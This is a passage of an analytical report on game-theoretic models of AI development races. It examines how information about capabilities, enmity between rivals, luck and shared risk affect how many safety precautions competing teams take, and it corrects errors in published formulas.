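| 2 | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 6.1% |

Each doubling of μ divides the private risk by four and the public risk by roughly two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private information only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if all n teams are weak. The chance that one team falls below a fixed capability is proportional to 1/μ, so the chance that all n do is proportional to 1/μⁿ. With public information, the winner takes risks if the top two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/μ however many teams there are.

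When skill matters far more than haste, almost all the remaining danger under public information comes from near ties. Two highly capable teams that know they are evenly matched will still take few precautions, while either would take complete precautions if it knew only its own capability.

### More teams can help, but only in private

The same reasoning explains the one situation in which adding teams can reduce the risk in the 2013 model. With private information, an additional team raises T, the capability at which a team starts to take complete precautions, so any given team becomes less careful. It also makes a weak winner less likely, since the winner is the best of a larger group. Armstrong and colleagues mention only the second effect when they explain why extra teams can reduce the risk, but the first explains why extra teams often increase it.

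With e = 0.5, T is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. If μ is 6, each of two teams has a one in four chance of being below 1.5, so both are below it in one race out of 16. Each of five teams has an even chance of being below 3, but all five are below it in only one race out of 32. The average risk in those races is also lower with five teams, a sixth instead of a third. Going from two teams to five therefore reduces the overall risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. But at μ = 1, no team can reach T in either case, and the extra teams only make everyone more reckless.

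| | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 55.6% | 72.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Public information | 41.7% | 67.2% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

With public information, extra teams raise the risk at any μ, because the best two of five are usually closer together than two teams on their own. (The figures are for e = 0.5 and were calculated for this report.)

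Armstrong and colleagues find that splitting up a large team to make a race safer is useful only in very specific situations. It would also require that the new teams not remember each other's capabilities. The benefit is small in absolute terms, because extra teams help only where the risk is already low. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already near 5% (calculated for this report).

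The number of teams matters more when deciding whether to share information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity are low, and to keep it private otherwise. But nobody has measured μ for AI. An adviser might know that enmity (e) is 0.5 and think that μ is equally likely to be 1 or 4. With two teams, moving from private to public information lowers the risk by 14 percentage points if μ is 1 and raises it by 7 if μ is 4, so sharing is better on average. With five teams, it lowers the risk by 5 points if μ is 1 and raises it by 23 if μ is 4, so secrecy is much better on average (calculated for this report). The right advice therefore depends on which companies or countries count as serious competitors, and observers of AI disagree about that.

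### What the model means by information

All of these results concern knowledge of capabilities. Teams in the model never observe a rival's precautions. They infer them from the capabilities they know or expect, assuming that the rival plays the equilibrium. We therefore cannot use the model to predict what would happen if laboratories could inspect each other's safety work, or learned what a rival intended to do with its AI.

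In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judges that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly beneficial. He argues that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that any team using a safety method that slows it down would lose. His uncertainty about capabilities is consistent with the 2013 model, in which openness about them had mixed results.

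A laboratory that publishes a new method lets its rivals use it, which narrows the gap between them. If the laboratory reveals only how good its systems are, and not how it built them, its rivals learn where they stand but the gap stays the same. Under public information, once the gap is too small for the leader to take complete precautions, each further point by which it closes lowers the leader's safety level by 1/e points, until the safety level reaches zero. At e = 0.5, a gap that shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the risk from 20% to 40% (calculated for this report).

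The model leaves out another kind of information, which is whether a rival is keeping a promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because each side can make its behaviour depend on what the other does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines such an agreement, in which two countries restrain their AI development. Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating, but voluntary cooperation breaks down if monitoring costs either country more than it gains from cooperating. Monitoring matters even more between similar rivals.

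Even information about capabilities can help once competitors can respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each slow down or speed up at any time. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system, it can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes speeding up more tempting and mutual restraint harder to sustain. The 2013 result still stands, but it concerns a single decision that no rival can respond to, so it is a poor argument against transparency between firms trying to slow down together.

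### Ignorance and error

In the 2013 model, teams can lack information but never hold false beliefs. A team that does not know a rival's capability still knows the range of possible values and how likely each one is. Real competitors often hold false beliefs, and one that overestimates its rival may hurry for no reason.

The atomic bomb is the usual example. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the project's incautious pace. The paper adds that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese progress in AI, and recommends that a centralised American project devote significant intelligence resources to assessing it accurately. Better information would reduce the danger here, unless it showed that the race really was close.

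Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical races to illustrate their account of private and public information. They arrange them by whether capabilities were public and by how far the competitor was from a capable leader:

- The space race stands for public information and a small gap. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 for everyone to see. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then gave the American programme new urgency, and a US satellite followed within four months.
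- The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons stands for public information and a large gap. States such as Argentina and Brazil, which knew that they were far behind, did not try to catch up.
- South Africa's secret nuclear programme stands for private information and a small gap. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 without setting off a race with its rivals.
- The race for intercontinental missiles stands for private information and a large gap. The US Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

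These cases are suggestive, but they do not test the model very well. In the missile race, the United States was ahead but believed it was behind, partly because the Soviet leadership exaggerated its production. But in the model, a team with private information knows its chances accurately. Secrecy made the American error possible, which is a different objection to secrecy from the one in the formulas. States that signed the nuclear treaty also received access to peaceful technology and faced retaliation if they built a bomb, so they had reasons to hold back besides being behind. The space race fits best, although Emery-Xu and colleagues' evidence for it concerns speed and money, not any cut in precautions.

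### How much real teams know

The model's most robust result, that ignorance is safest, holds only when teams do not know even their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a lower bound on what a competitor could know, since a state would probably have some idea of how to build a new technology. They think private information is more realistic, because states guard their programmes.

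The leading AI companies know things about themselves that outsiders do not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and the pace of their own progress. METR passed on only what the companies approved, and it tried not to invite comparisons between them. An outside evaluator can therefore examine the risks at several competitors without telling each one where it stands relative to the others. In the model, telling them would turn private information into public information.

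Results on public tests give rivals some idea of the gap between them, but often a poor one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Differences that small could be random noise, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, there was little room left for improvement. A new, harder test also separates models poorly at first, because most of them fail most of it. Such tests distinguish the leaders only for a while between these two stages, so companies know more about each other's capabilities at some times than at others.

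A company can also know exactly how good its systems are without knowing its x, because no test measures how far away the finished AI is or how much complete precautions would slow the company down. The companies of 2026 know their own models in detail, but in this respect they may be closer to the ignorance that Armstrong and colleagues assumed than that knowledge suggests.

Teams are unlikely to remain ignorant of their own capabilities, because research brings a team closer to the goal and also shows it how far it still has to go. A team that learns its own capability would leave the model's safest case, even if nobody had decided to share anything. The remaining choice is between private and public information, and which is safer depends on μ, e and the number of teams.

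## When a rival's victory is ranked below catastrophe

So far, enmity (e) has been at most 1, the level at which a team considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster. Above 1, a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. At e = 2, a rival's success is worth −1, as far below a disaster as the team's own success is above it. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out, and including it changes which kind of information is safest.

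Hatred is not strictly necessary, as the conversion formula, e = (W − R)/(W − D), shows. Suppose that the disaster is an accident that leads to a ban on the technology. A company has an existing business worth 2, which would be worth 10 if it won the race. A ban would leave the business as it is, while a rival's success would destroy it. The company's enmity is then (10 − 0)/(10 − 2) = 1.25, although it cares only about its own income. If the disaster destroyed the business too, e would be 1. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

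### Later models stop at 1

Four later models use enmity or something equivalent, and none of them goes above 1. Bova and colleagues keep the original range from 0 to 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues exclude 0 but include 1, so a state in their model is never worse off when a rival succeeds than when a disaster occurs. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) keep enmity strictly below 1, which they call an important limit on where their analysis applies. They have in mind leaders who would each prefer a world dominated by the other side to one in which nuclear war had annihilated both countries.

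The fourth model appears to go further than it does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. (This W is not the W of the conversion formula.) They say that, unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows a catastrophe to cost more than a win is worth. But converting their payoffs gives

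e = W/(1 + C)

which never exceeds 1 and falls as C rises. A very costly catastrophe is simply a case of low enmity, which the 2013 model already covered.

A brief search found no model with enmity above 1, though one may exist. The analysis from here to the discussion of evidence at the end is therefore original to this report. It extends the 2013 model to enmity above 1 for two teams and keeps all its other assumptions.

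### With public information, hatred reaches a limit

In the earlier race, team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, and both teams know this. When enmity e is at most 1, A can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap of 0.2. At e = 1, that level is 0.2, and B takes no precautions.

Putting e = 2 into the same formula would give A a safety level of 0.1. That answer is wrong, because the formula assumes that B can cut its own safety far enough to threaten A. To threaten an A that chose anything between 0.1 and 0.2, B would need a negative safety level. B is already at zero and has nothing left to cut, so A can stay at 0.2 however much B hates it. The leader's safety level is therefore

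s = Δ for any e of 1 or more

with a maximum of 1 as before.

This is a Nash equilibrium if ties go to the leader. A would lose the race if it raised its safety level above 0.2, and its AI would be more likely to fail if it lowered that level. B loses whatever it does. There is no other equilibrium unless the teams choose at random. If A's safety level were above 0.2, B could gain by overtaking while still taking some precautions. If B were taking precautions, A could take more and still win, but B could then overtake by dropping some of its own.

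Below e = 1, the less safe equilibria were hard to believe because they required a runner-up that would have been worse off winning than losing. At e = 2, B would rather win and cause a disaster than lose, because it gets −0.2 by losing and would get 0 by winning with no precautions.

### In the other two cases, safety keeps falling

With no information, both teams choose a safety level s = μ/(2e), and this remains an equilibrium when e is above 1. Winning instead of losing is worth es to a team, which in equilibrium equals μ/2 for any e. A team considering a change of any size in its precautions therefore faces the same trade-off at e = 4 as at e = 1. With μ = 1 and e = 4, both teams choose a safety level of 0.125 and have an expected payoff of −0.125. A team's expected payoff would fall to −0.144 if it alone dropped its precautions entirely, and to −0.136 if it alone doubled them.

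The rule x/(1 + e) also still holds when information is private. At any level of enmity, a team does best to follow it if its rival does. Both teams' safety levels shrink towards zero as enmity grows, because a team that does not know its rival's capability can always slightly improve its chances of winning by cutting safety a little more.

For μ = 1, the disaster risks are:

| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
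|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

Once enmity (e) exceeds 1, public information is safer than private information, and at 1.5 it becomes safer than no information too. Above 3, private information is also safer than no information, which completely reverses the original order. The claim that having no information is always safest therefore depends on the limit on enmity set in 2013.

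The last reversal happens because strong teams start to become more careful when they know they are strong. At enmities up to 1, a team never becomes more careful after learning its own capability. At e = 4, a team with no information chooses a safety level of 0.125, while a team that knows it has the highest possible capability chooses 0.2. Weak teams still become more reckless when they learn their capability, but they usually lose.

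When capability matters more, public information becomes the safest case at a higher level of enmity. This threshold is about 1.7 with μ = 2 and about 4.5 with μ = 8. It exists for any μ because, as enmity rises, the risk in the other two cases approaches 100% while the risk under public information stays where it was at e = 1.

It does not follow that such teams would agree to share what they know. Before the capabilities are drawn, each team has an even chance of winning, so if S is the winner's average safety level, each can expect

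S/2 + (1 − e)S/2 = S(1 − e/2)

Up to an enmity of 2, a safer race is better for both teams. Above 2, the expression is negative and a safer race is worse for both, because each team loses more from a rival's win than it gains from its own. At e = 4, a team's expected utility is −0.125 with no information and −0.333 with public information. Both teams would prefer no information, and both would prefer certain disaster to any race. An outsider who wanted to reduce the risk by publishing the teams' capabilities would have to do so against their wishes.

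### When one side hates more than the other

The 2013 model gives every team the same enmity. With two teams and public information, it is simple to let them differ. The leader has to choose a safety level at which the runner-up will not challenge it, so what matters is how the runner-up feels about losing. If B's enmity is e_B, A's safety level is

s = Δ/e_B if e_B is below 1, and Δ if it is 1 or more

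again with a maximum of 1. A's own enmity does not appear. A gets s by winning, and if it let B win, B's safety level would be lower than s, so A prefers to win even if it bears B no ill will.

In the race with a gap of 0.2, the risk is 20% if B's enmity is 0.25, 60% if it is 0.5 and 80% if it is 1 or more. The leader's enmity towards its rival does not affect how careful the leader is. Efforts to build trust would therefore do the most good on the side that is behind. Stafford and colleagues give two examples that fit this, in which only the pursuer's attitude differs. They think that if the United States were developing a new weapon, the United Kingdom would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, while Russia might.

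Over many races, each side is behind half the time, so the average risk is halfway between the risks for the two enmities. With μ = 1, if one team has an enmity of 0.5 and the other has an enmity of 1 or more, the average risk is 54.2%. It would be 41.7% if both were at 0.5 and 66.7% if both were at 1 or more.

With no information, neither team knows whether it is ahead, and each team's choice of safety level depends on both teams' enmities. If the enmities are 0.5 and 1, and μ is again 1, the more hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and the other about 0.78, which gives a 28% risk of catastrophe. Two teams with enmity 0.5 would both take complete precautions, and two with enmity 1 would both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each team is thus more careful when its rival is less hostile.

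The result for public information assumes that A knows B's enmity. If A wrongly believes that B's enmity is 1 when it is 0.5, A chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the risk rises from 60% to 80%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, American developers may be making a similar mistake by greatly overestimating how desperate their Chinese rivals are to win.

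### What a losing side would do next

The weakest part of this extension is the assumption that the loser accepts the result. When enmity is below 1, the loser is better off if the winner's AI works, but above 1 the loser is better off if the AI fails and so has a reason to sabotage it.

Suppose the losing team can sabotage the winner's AI without giving anything up, and that this turns half of all successes into disasters. Teams would always do this if their enmity were above 1 and never if it were below 1. Sabotage halves both the value of winning and the harm of losing, so the teams choose the same precautions as before, but the AI succeeds half as often. With μ = 1 and public information, the risk of disaster jumps from 66.7% to 83.3% as enmity passes 1. At e = 4 it is 93.8% with no information, 93.3% with private information and still 83.3% with public information. The three cases rank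 in the same order as they do without sabotage, but the limit on the risk is much less reassuring.

The loser may not need to reach the winner's system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their model, that a state that lost the race might still develop superintelligence. A loser with an enmity above 1 could finish its own AI without precautions and welcome the resulting disaster. The 2013 model assumes that losing teams never finish, an assumption that matters much more when losers can gain from a catastrophe.

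Sabotage that only slows a rival down is different, since it can appeal to a team with any enmity above 0. "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" considers whether states would attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeded. According to the paper, cyberattacks would probably not be enough, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. But the paper says that either might risk nuclear war if the other were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage. A state could take that risk even if it regarded nuclear war as the worst possible outcome.

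### Does anyone rank the outcomes this way?

Willingness to take a catastrophic risk is poor evidence of enmity above 1. Suppose a state is certain to lose to a rival with safe AI unless it takes a gamble that brings victory with probability 1 − r and disaster with probability r. Losing is worth 1 − e and the gamble is worth 1 − r, so the state gambles whenever r is less than e. Accepting a 10% risk shows only that its enmity is above 0.1. To show enmity above 1, it would have to prefer certain disaster to the rival's safe success.

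If the rival's AI is dangerous too, the gamble reveals even less. A state with an enmity of 0.1 would accept a risk of up to 28% to beat a rival whose AI had a 20% chance of causing a disaster. (Both calculations were made for this report.)

In the two-player model of Roussel and colleagues, states may also race even though they consider a catastrophe much worse than defeat. The payoffs do not require states to fear a rival's advantage more than catastrophe, although Roussel and colleagues describe one outcome, which they call Preemption, as a race in which states do. For example, suppose two equally capable states value losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1.5, so that their enmity is 0.4. With the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a racing state, and little uncertainty about the technology, each state does better by racing whatever the other does (calculated for this report from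 their formulas).

Much of the historical evidence concerns risks of this kind. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that a subordinate might start a war by mistake, but he wanted to be sure of stopping an invasion even if communications failed. He kept the decision secret, so it could not have been meant to deter anyone. It is therefore good evidence that he accepted some risk of nuclear war to avoid losing a conventional one, though it does not show that he would have preferred nuclear war to defeat.

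The first nuclear test is a weaker example, because Germany had already surrendered and those who went ahead thought the risk of catastrophe was small. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the government to delay so that the scientists could do more calculations. The team found the danger improbable, though some remained worried until the test.

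Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" ranks defeat below death, which is an enmity above 1. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, interpret it more cautiously, as meaning that people saw losing to an adversary as worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. An enmity of 0.1 or 0.2 would be enough to explain that. A slogan is also a poor guide to what people would do, since anyone who wants to deter an enemy has a reason to sound willing to die.

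A leader can care about safety and still rank a rival's victory below catastrophe. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence and build a lead large enough that it could give up part of it to work on safety. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Someone with an enmity of 2 could have given the same advice, because in the model even a leader that would prefer a disaster to its rival's success wants its own AI to work.

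Experiments can separate behaviour from preferences better than history can. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices after controlling for their position in the race and what had happened earlier. This is another reason not to infer what competitors want from how recklessly they race, although the experiment did not measure how participants ranked a rival's victory against a shared catastrophe.

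Pollsters could ask for that comparison directly, but the polls that Roussel and colleagues cite don't. In one, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This measures concern about the disaster but doesn't measure how respondents would feel if China built a safe superintelligence first. To measure enmity, a poll would have to ask respondents to choose between that outcome and a catastrophe.

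## How luck in the race changes the effect of information

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research is less predictable, because a weaker group may happen to try the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model in a paper published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (online 2023, print 2024). They keep the 2013 assumptions, except that they limit the race to two states. Their main conclusion is that public information is more dangerous than private information when luck plays a small part, but not when it plays a larger one. The first claim is sound for many races, but the second appears to rest on a mistake.

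### From a lead to a chance of winning

The difference between the two states' scores now gives only a probability of winning:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z, and the lead is a state's score minus its rival's. The decisiveness of the race is m. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever the scores. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

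| Decisiveness (m) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | 99% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 100% |

In the first section's race, team A scored 0.3 with a safety level of 0.5, and team B scored 0.4 with a safety level of 0.2. B was certain to win, so the risk of disaster was 80%. With m at 5, B wins only 62% of the time. The more careful A wins the rest, and the risk falls to 69%. (The table and this example were calculated for this report.)

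Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. An earlier draft of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests that m would be high for AI if developers could reach transformative AI by running known methods on more computing power, and low if they still had to discover the right algorithm.

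This kind of luck differs from the ignorance in the no-information case, where a state does not know whether its resources help it build the technology. When luck affects the race, a state may know exactly how good its laboratories are and still be unable to predict which laboratory will make the discovery.

### Why luck makes competitors more careful

A state that cuts its precautions gives up some safety for certain, in return for a better chance of winning. Luck makes that improvement smaller. If a state's chance of winning is p and it cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance rises by

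m × p(1 − p) × ε

In an even race, p is one half and the rise is mε/4. Suppose that the two states have the same capability and both choose s. As before, winning instead of losing is worth es, and the extra danger matters only if the state wins, so

gain from the cut = mε/4 × es

cost of the cut = ε × 1/2

The two are equal when s = 2/(em). At e = 1, the states take complete precautions if m is 2 or less, half of complete precautions if m is 4, and a fifth if m is 10. As m grows, safety falls towards zero, as in the 2013 result for two teams that know they are equally capable.

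When states do not know their capabilities, p could take many values, and the relevant quantity is the average of m × p(1 − p) over all of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues express the result as

s = μ/(2e × [F(μ) − F(0)])

with a maximum of 1. The term in square brackets is the probability that a capability still lies between 0 and μ after luck has been added to it. With almost no luck, that probability is close to 1 and the formula becomes μ/(2e), as in 2013. More luck makes the probability smaller and the states more careful. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is zero at m = 2, 31% at m = 5, 42% at m = 10 and 50% in the limit (calculated for this report).

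The paper states that under no information and private information, any risk above zero always rises with decisiveness. For public information, it proves only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that is almost pure chance. In the simulations with public information, the risk climbs steeply at first, then falls slightly once decisiveness (m) passes about 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues look for this effect in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how far a given investment would advance the work. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb. It sharply increased its spending, to 0.4%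 of national income in 1944, and later went ahead with the first nuclear test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere.

The sequence fits the model, but much else changed over the same years. The war spread, which probably raised enmity as well as decisiveness. Most of the evidence also concerns secrecy and spending. A government that learns a weapon is feasible has good reason to spend more on it even without a rival, and publishing physics papers is not a safety precaution in the model's sense.

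### What states learn from disclosure

As explained earlier, disclosure makes states more careful if it reveals a wide gap between them and less careful if it reveals a narrow one. Whether it helps on average depends on which discovery is more common and how strongly states react to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that luck tips the balance in favour of disclosure. Their main simulation sets μ at 1.44 and e at 0.9. In it, public information is the more dangerous of the two when m is above about 6 and the safer one below that. Emery and colleagues give exact values on either side of the change. At m = 4, the risk is 36% with private information and 31% with public information. At m = 7, it is 45% and 47%. (The draft prints an enmity of 0.2 beside these values, but recalculating the public ones shows that they belong to 0.9.)

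They attribute the change to how quickly states respond as the race becomes less decisive. Two states that know they are close lose most of their reason to cut corners, because a small lead no longer guarantees victory. States with private information never know that they are close, so they already had less reason to react to small leads. Their precautions therefore rise more slowly as m falls.

The published paper supports this explanation with an expression for the effect of a state's score on its chance of winning, which it mislabels as the effect of decisiveness. Two states with equal scores have even odds at any level of decisiveness, m. Decisiveness does change how far a state can shift those odds by cutting precautions, and the explanation needs only this effect.

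### The printed condition

For a race without luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues state that public information is riskier than private information if

μ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e)

The cube should be a square, as noted earlier. To check this, compare the 2013 formulas for two teams. When μ is at least 1 + e, the risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) with private information, and the formula for public information simplifies to (3μe − e²)/(3μ²). The second is larger when

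μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

The cube also appears in the draft by Emery and colleagues, who attribute the condition to the 2013 model, and in the August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Even the corrected condition gives the crossover only when enmity is at most about 0.62, because at higher enmities the two risks become equal at a μ below 1 + e, where a different formula for private information applies. The simulation uses an enmity of 0.9. The printed condition would put the crossover for that enmity at μ = 2.84, which would make public information safer at μ = 1.44 in a race without luck. By the correct formulas, the crossover is almost exactly 1.44, and both risks are 49%. (This comparison was calculated for this report.) The simulation therefore starts from a tie, so a small change in either risk can alter the ranking.

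### A problem with the reversal

The misprint does not affect the simulation, but the formula for private information does. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state with private information chooses

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x, F is the same distribution as before and safety again cannot exceed 1. Without luck, this gives the correct 2013 rule, x/(1 + e). With luck, it does not describe an equilibrium of the race that the paper sets out.

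The problem is clear when μ is so small that the two states have practically the same capability. Neither has anything to learn about the other, so the three information cases should give the same safety level. The formulas for no information and public information both give 2/(em), which is 0.5 at e = 1 and m = 4, but the formula for private information gives 0.35. If both states chose 0.35, each would have an expected payoff of 0.175. Either state could then increase its expected payoff to 0.181 by raising its own safety level to 0.45 and winning 40% of the time, so 0.35 cannot be an equilibrium.

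The mistake seems to come from the proof in Emery and colleagues' draft, which adds luck to the rival's capability and then lets the rival choose its precautions as if it had this adjusted capability. But in the race, luck acts after the states have chosen their precautions. A weak state that will turn out to be lucky does not know this in advance, so it chooses the precautions of a weak state.

One can instead solve numerically for a rule that no state would gain by departing from when luck comes last. For the paper's main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risks are then as follows (all but the published private risks at m = 4 and m = 7 were calculated for this report):

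| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, recalculated | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The reversal disappears, with private information safer than public information by about the same amount at m = 4 and m = 7. The calculated values for public information match the draft's, so the two sets of results differ only in the private case.

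Luck can reverse the 2013 model's ranking, making private information safer than public information. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk in the 2013 model is 41.7% with public information and 55.6% with private information. With luck included, at m = 10, the risks are about 35% with public information and 31% with private information (calculated for this report).

Luck makes states act more safely at every level of capability when information is private, but only in close races when it is public. In the 2013 model, the weakest possible state is certain to lose, and its recklessness pushes all the stronger ones to take more risks. Luck gives even the weakest state some chance of winning, and therefore a reason to make its AI safe. In one example, luck raises the safety level of a state with a capability of 0.25 from 0.17 to 0.47, and that of a state with a capability of 0.75 from 0.5 to 0.76.

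With public information, luck also makes two equal states more careful, raising their safety level from zero to 0.4. But it makes a lopsided race more dangerous. If the gap is 0.4, the leader in the 2013 model chooses a safety level of 0.8 and always wins, so the risk is 20%. At m = 10, the less careful state wins about one race in five, and the risk rises to 28%.

These recalculations are approximate and cover only a few cases, but a more general result, derived for this report, supports them. When capabilities differ only slightly, private information is safer than public information at any enmity above 0, unless luck is so strong that both states take complete precautions anyway. This is nearly the opposite of the published claim, because luck can easily overcome small differences in capability.

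Emery-Xu and colleagues are therefore right that the effect of information depends on decisiveness, but their evidence does not show that more luck favours disclosure. Two other findings seem more reliable. The risk under private information still rises with decisiveness in the recalculated example, and having no information is still the safest case. But the published proofs of both findings use the faulty formula and would have to be redone. The draft compares no information with public information only in graphs for selected values, and the published paper makes no general claim about that comparison.

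### When the loser's technology can also fail

The 2013 model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real programmes often run dangerous tests before anyone has won, and a losing state may already have a system powerful enough to do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making the probability of avoiding a disaster

γ × winner's safety level + (1 − γ) × loser's safety level

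where γ runs from 0.5 to 1. At 1, only the winner's precautions count, as in 2013. At 0.5, both sides' precautions count equally.

With no information, the safety level becomes

s = μ × [1 − e(1 − γ)]/(2e × [F(μ) − F(0)])

again with a maximum of 1. (The paper writes the numerator in a different but equivalent form.) Take μ = 1 and e = 0.5, and leave luck aside. If only the winner's precautions count, both states take complete precautions. If both sides' precautions count equally, they choose a safety level of 0.75, so the risk rises from zero to 25%. At an enmity of 1, it rises from 50% to 75%. (Both examples were calculated for this report.)

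States take fewer precautions when there are more ways for a disaster to happen, because each state then gives up some chance of winning alone, while part of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival. At an enmity of 1, a state places no value on a rival's safe success, so its precautions help it only if it wins, and even then they determine only a share γ of the outcome.

Economists call this a public-good problem, and the paper gives pollution as an example. Since 1985, countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions. A country keeps more of the benefit from cutting its own sulphur emissions, which corresponds to a higher γ.

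The loser's precautions may also be worse than the winner's, because losers are more often the weaker side and weak states tend to take more risks. Emery and colleagues add that a low-capability state may instead take complete precautions if enmity is low and its precautions affect whether its rival's success is safe. Such a state expects to lose but still cares about that safety. States of moderately high capability then take the greatest risks, and because they win more often, the overall risk can still rise.

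For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations at m = 5 and m = 10. In both, the risk rises as the loser contributes a larger share of it. Shared responsibility and high decisiveness also make enmity more harmful, and together they can bring the risk near its maximum even when enmity is fairly low. The private-information case uses the same method as the faulty formula, so its exact values are doubtful, but the public-good problem does not depend on that method.

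In the draft, Emery and colleagues infer that AI may need multilateral regulation if losing developers contribute to the danger. Rules that apply only to the leader would miss the competitors with the most reason to cut corners. The assumption that losers add to the danger is probably more relevant to AI than the original assumption, since several developers already build and operate advanced systems at the same time.

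### When states differ in how much they fear a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend their model to let the harm from a disaster vary from state to state, independently of capability. Their comparison of democracies and autocracies depends on this extension. A state that fears a disaster more has a lower enmity. The earlier example of two teams with enmities of 0.5 and 1 therefore shows why an autocracy adds to the danger even when its rival is a democracy. With no information, the less hostile team would take complete precautions against a rival like itself, but it takes fewer against the more hostile team.

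The result about fear of disaster is more secure than the result about regimes. The model assumes that democracies and autocracies differ, but a democracy may hide a weapons programme from voters who would object to its risks. The Manhattan Project, for example, was run by a democracy and still went ahead with its test.

### Cases chosen to illustrate the model

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their four historical races illustrations, but do not explain how they chose them or report how many others they considered. A fair test would have fixed the criteria first and then counted the races that fit and those that did not. It would also have needed a measure of precautions, but the table summarising the cases only rates the risk as high or low.

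Emery-Xu and colleagues give two different accounts of the missile race. In the published version of their paper, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal in the hope that the United States would give up, but the plan backfired. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In the August 2023 manuscript, Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and therefore developed their missiles more slowly. By 1961, however, the Soviet Union was far behind.

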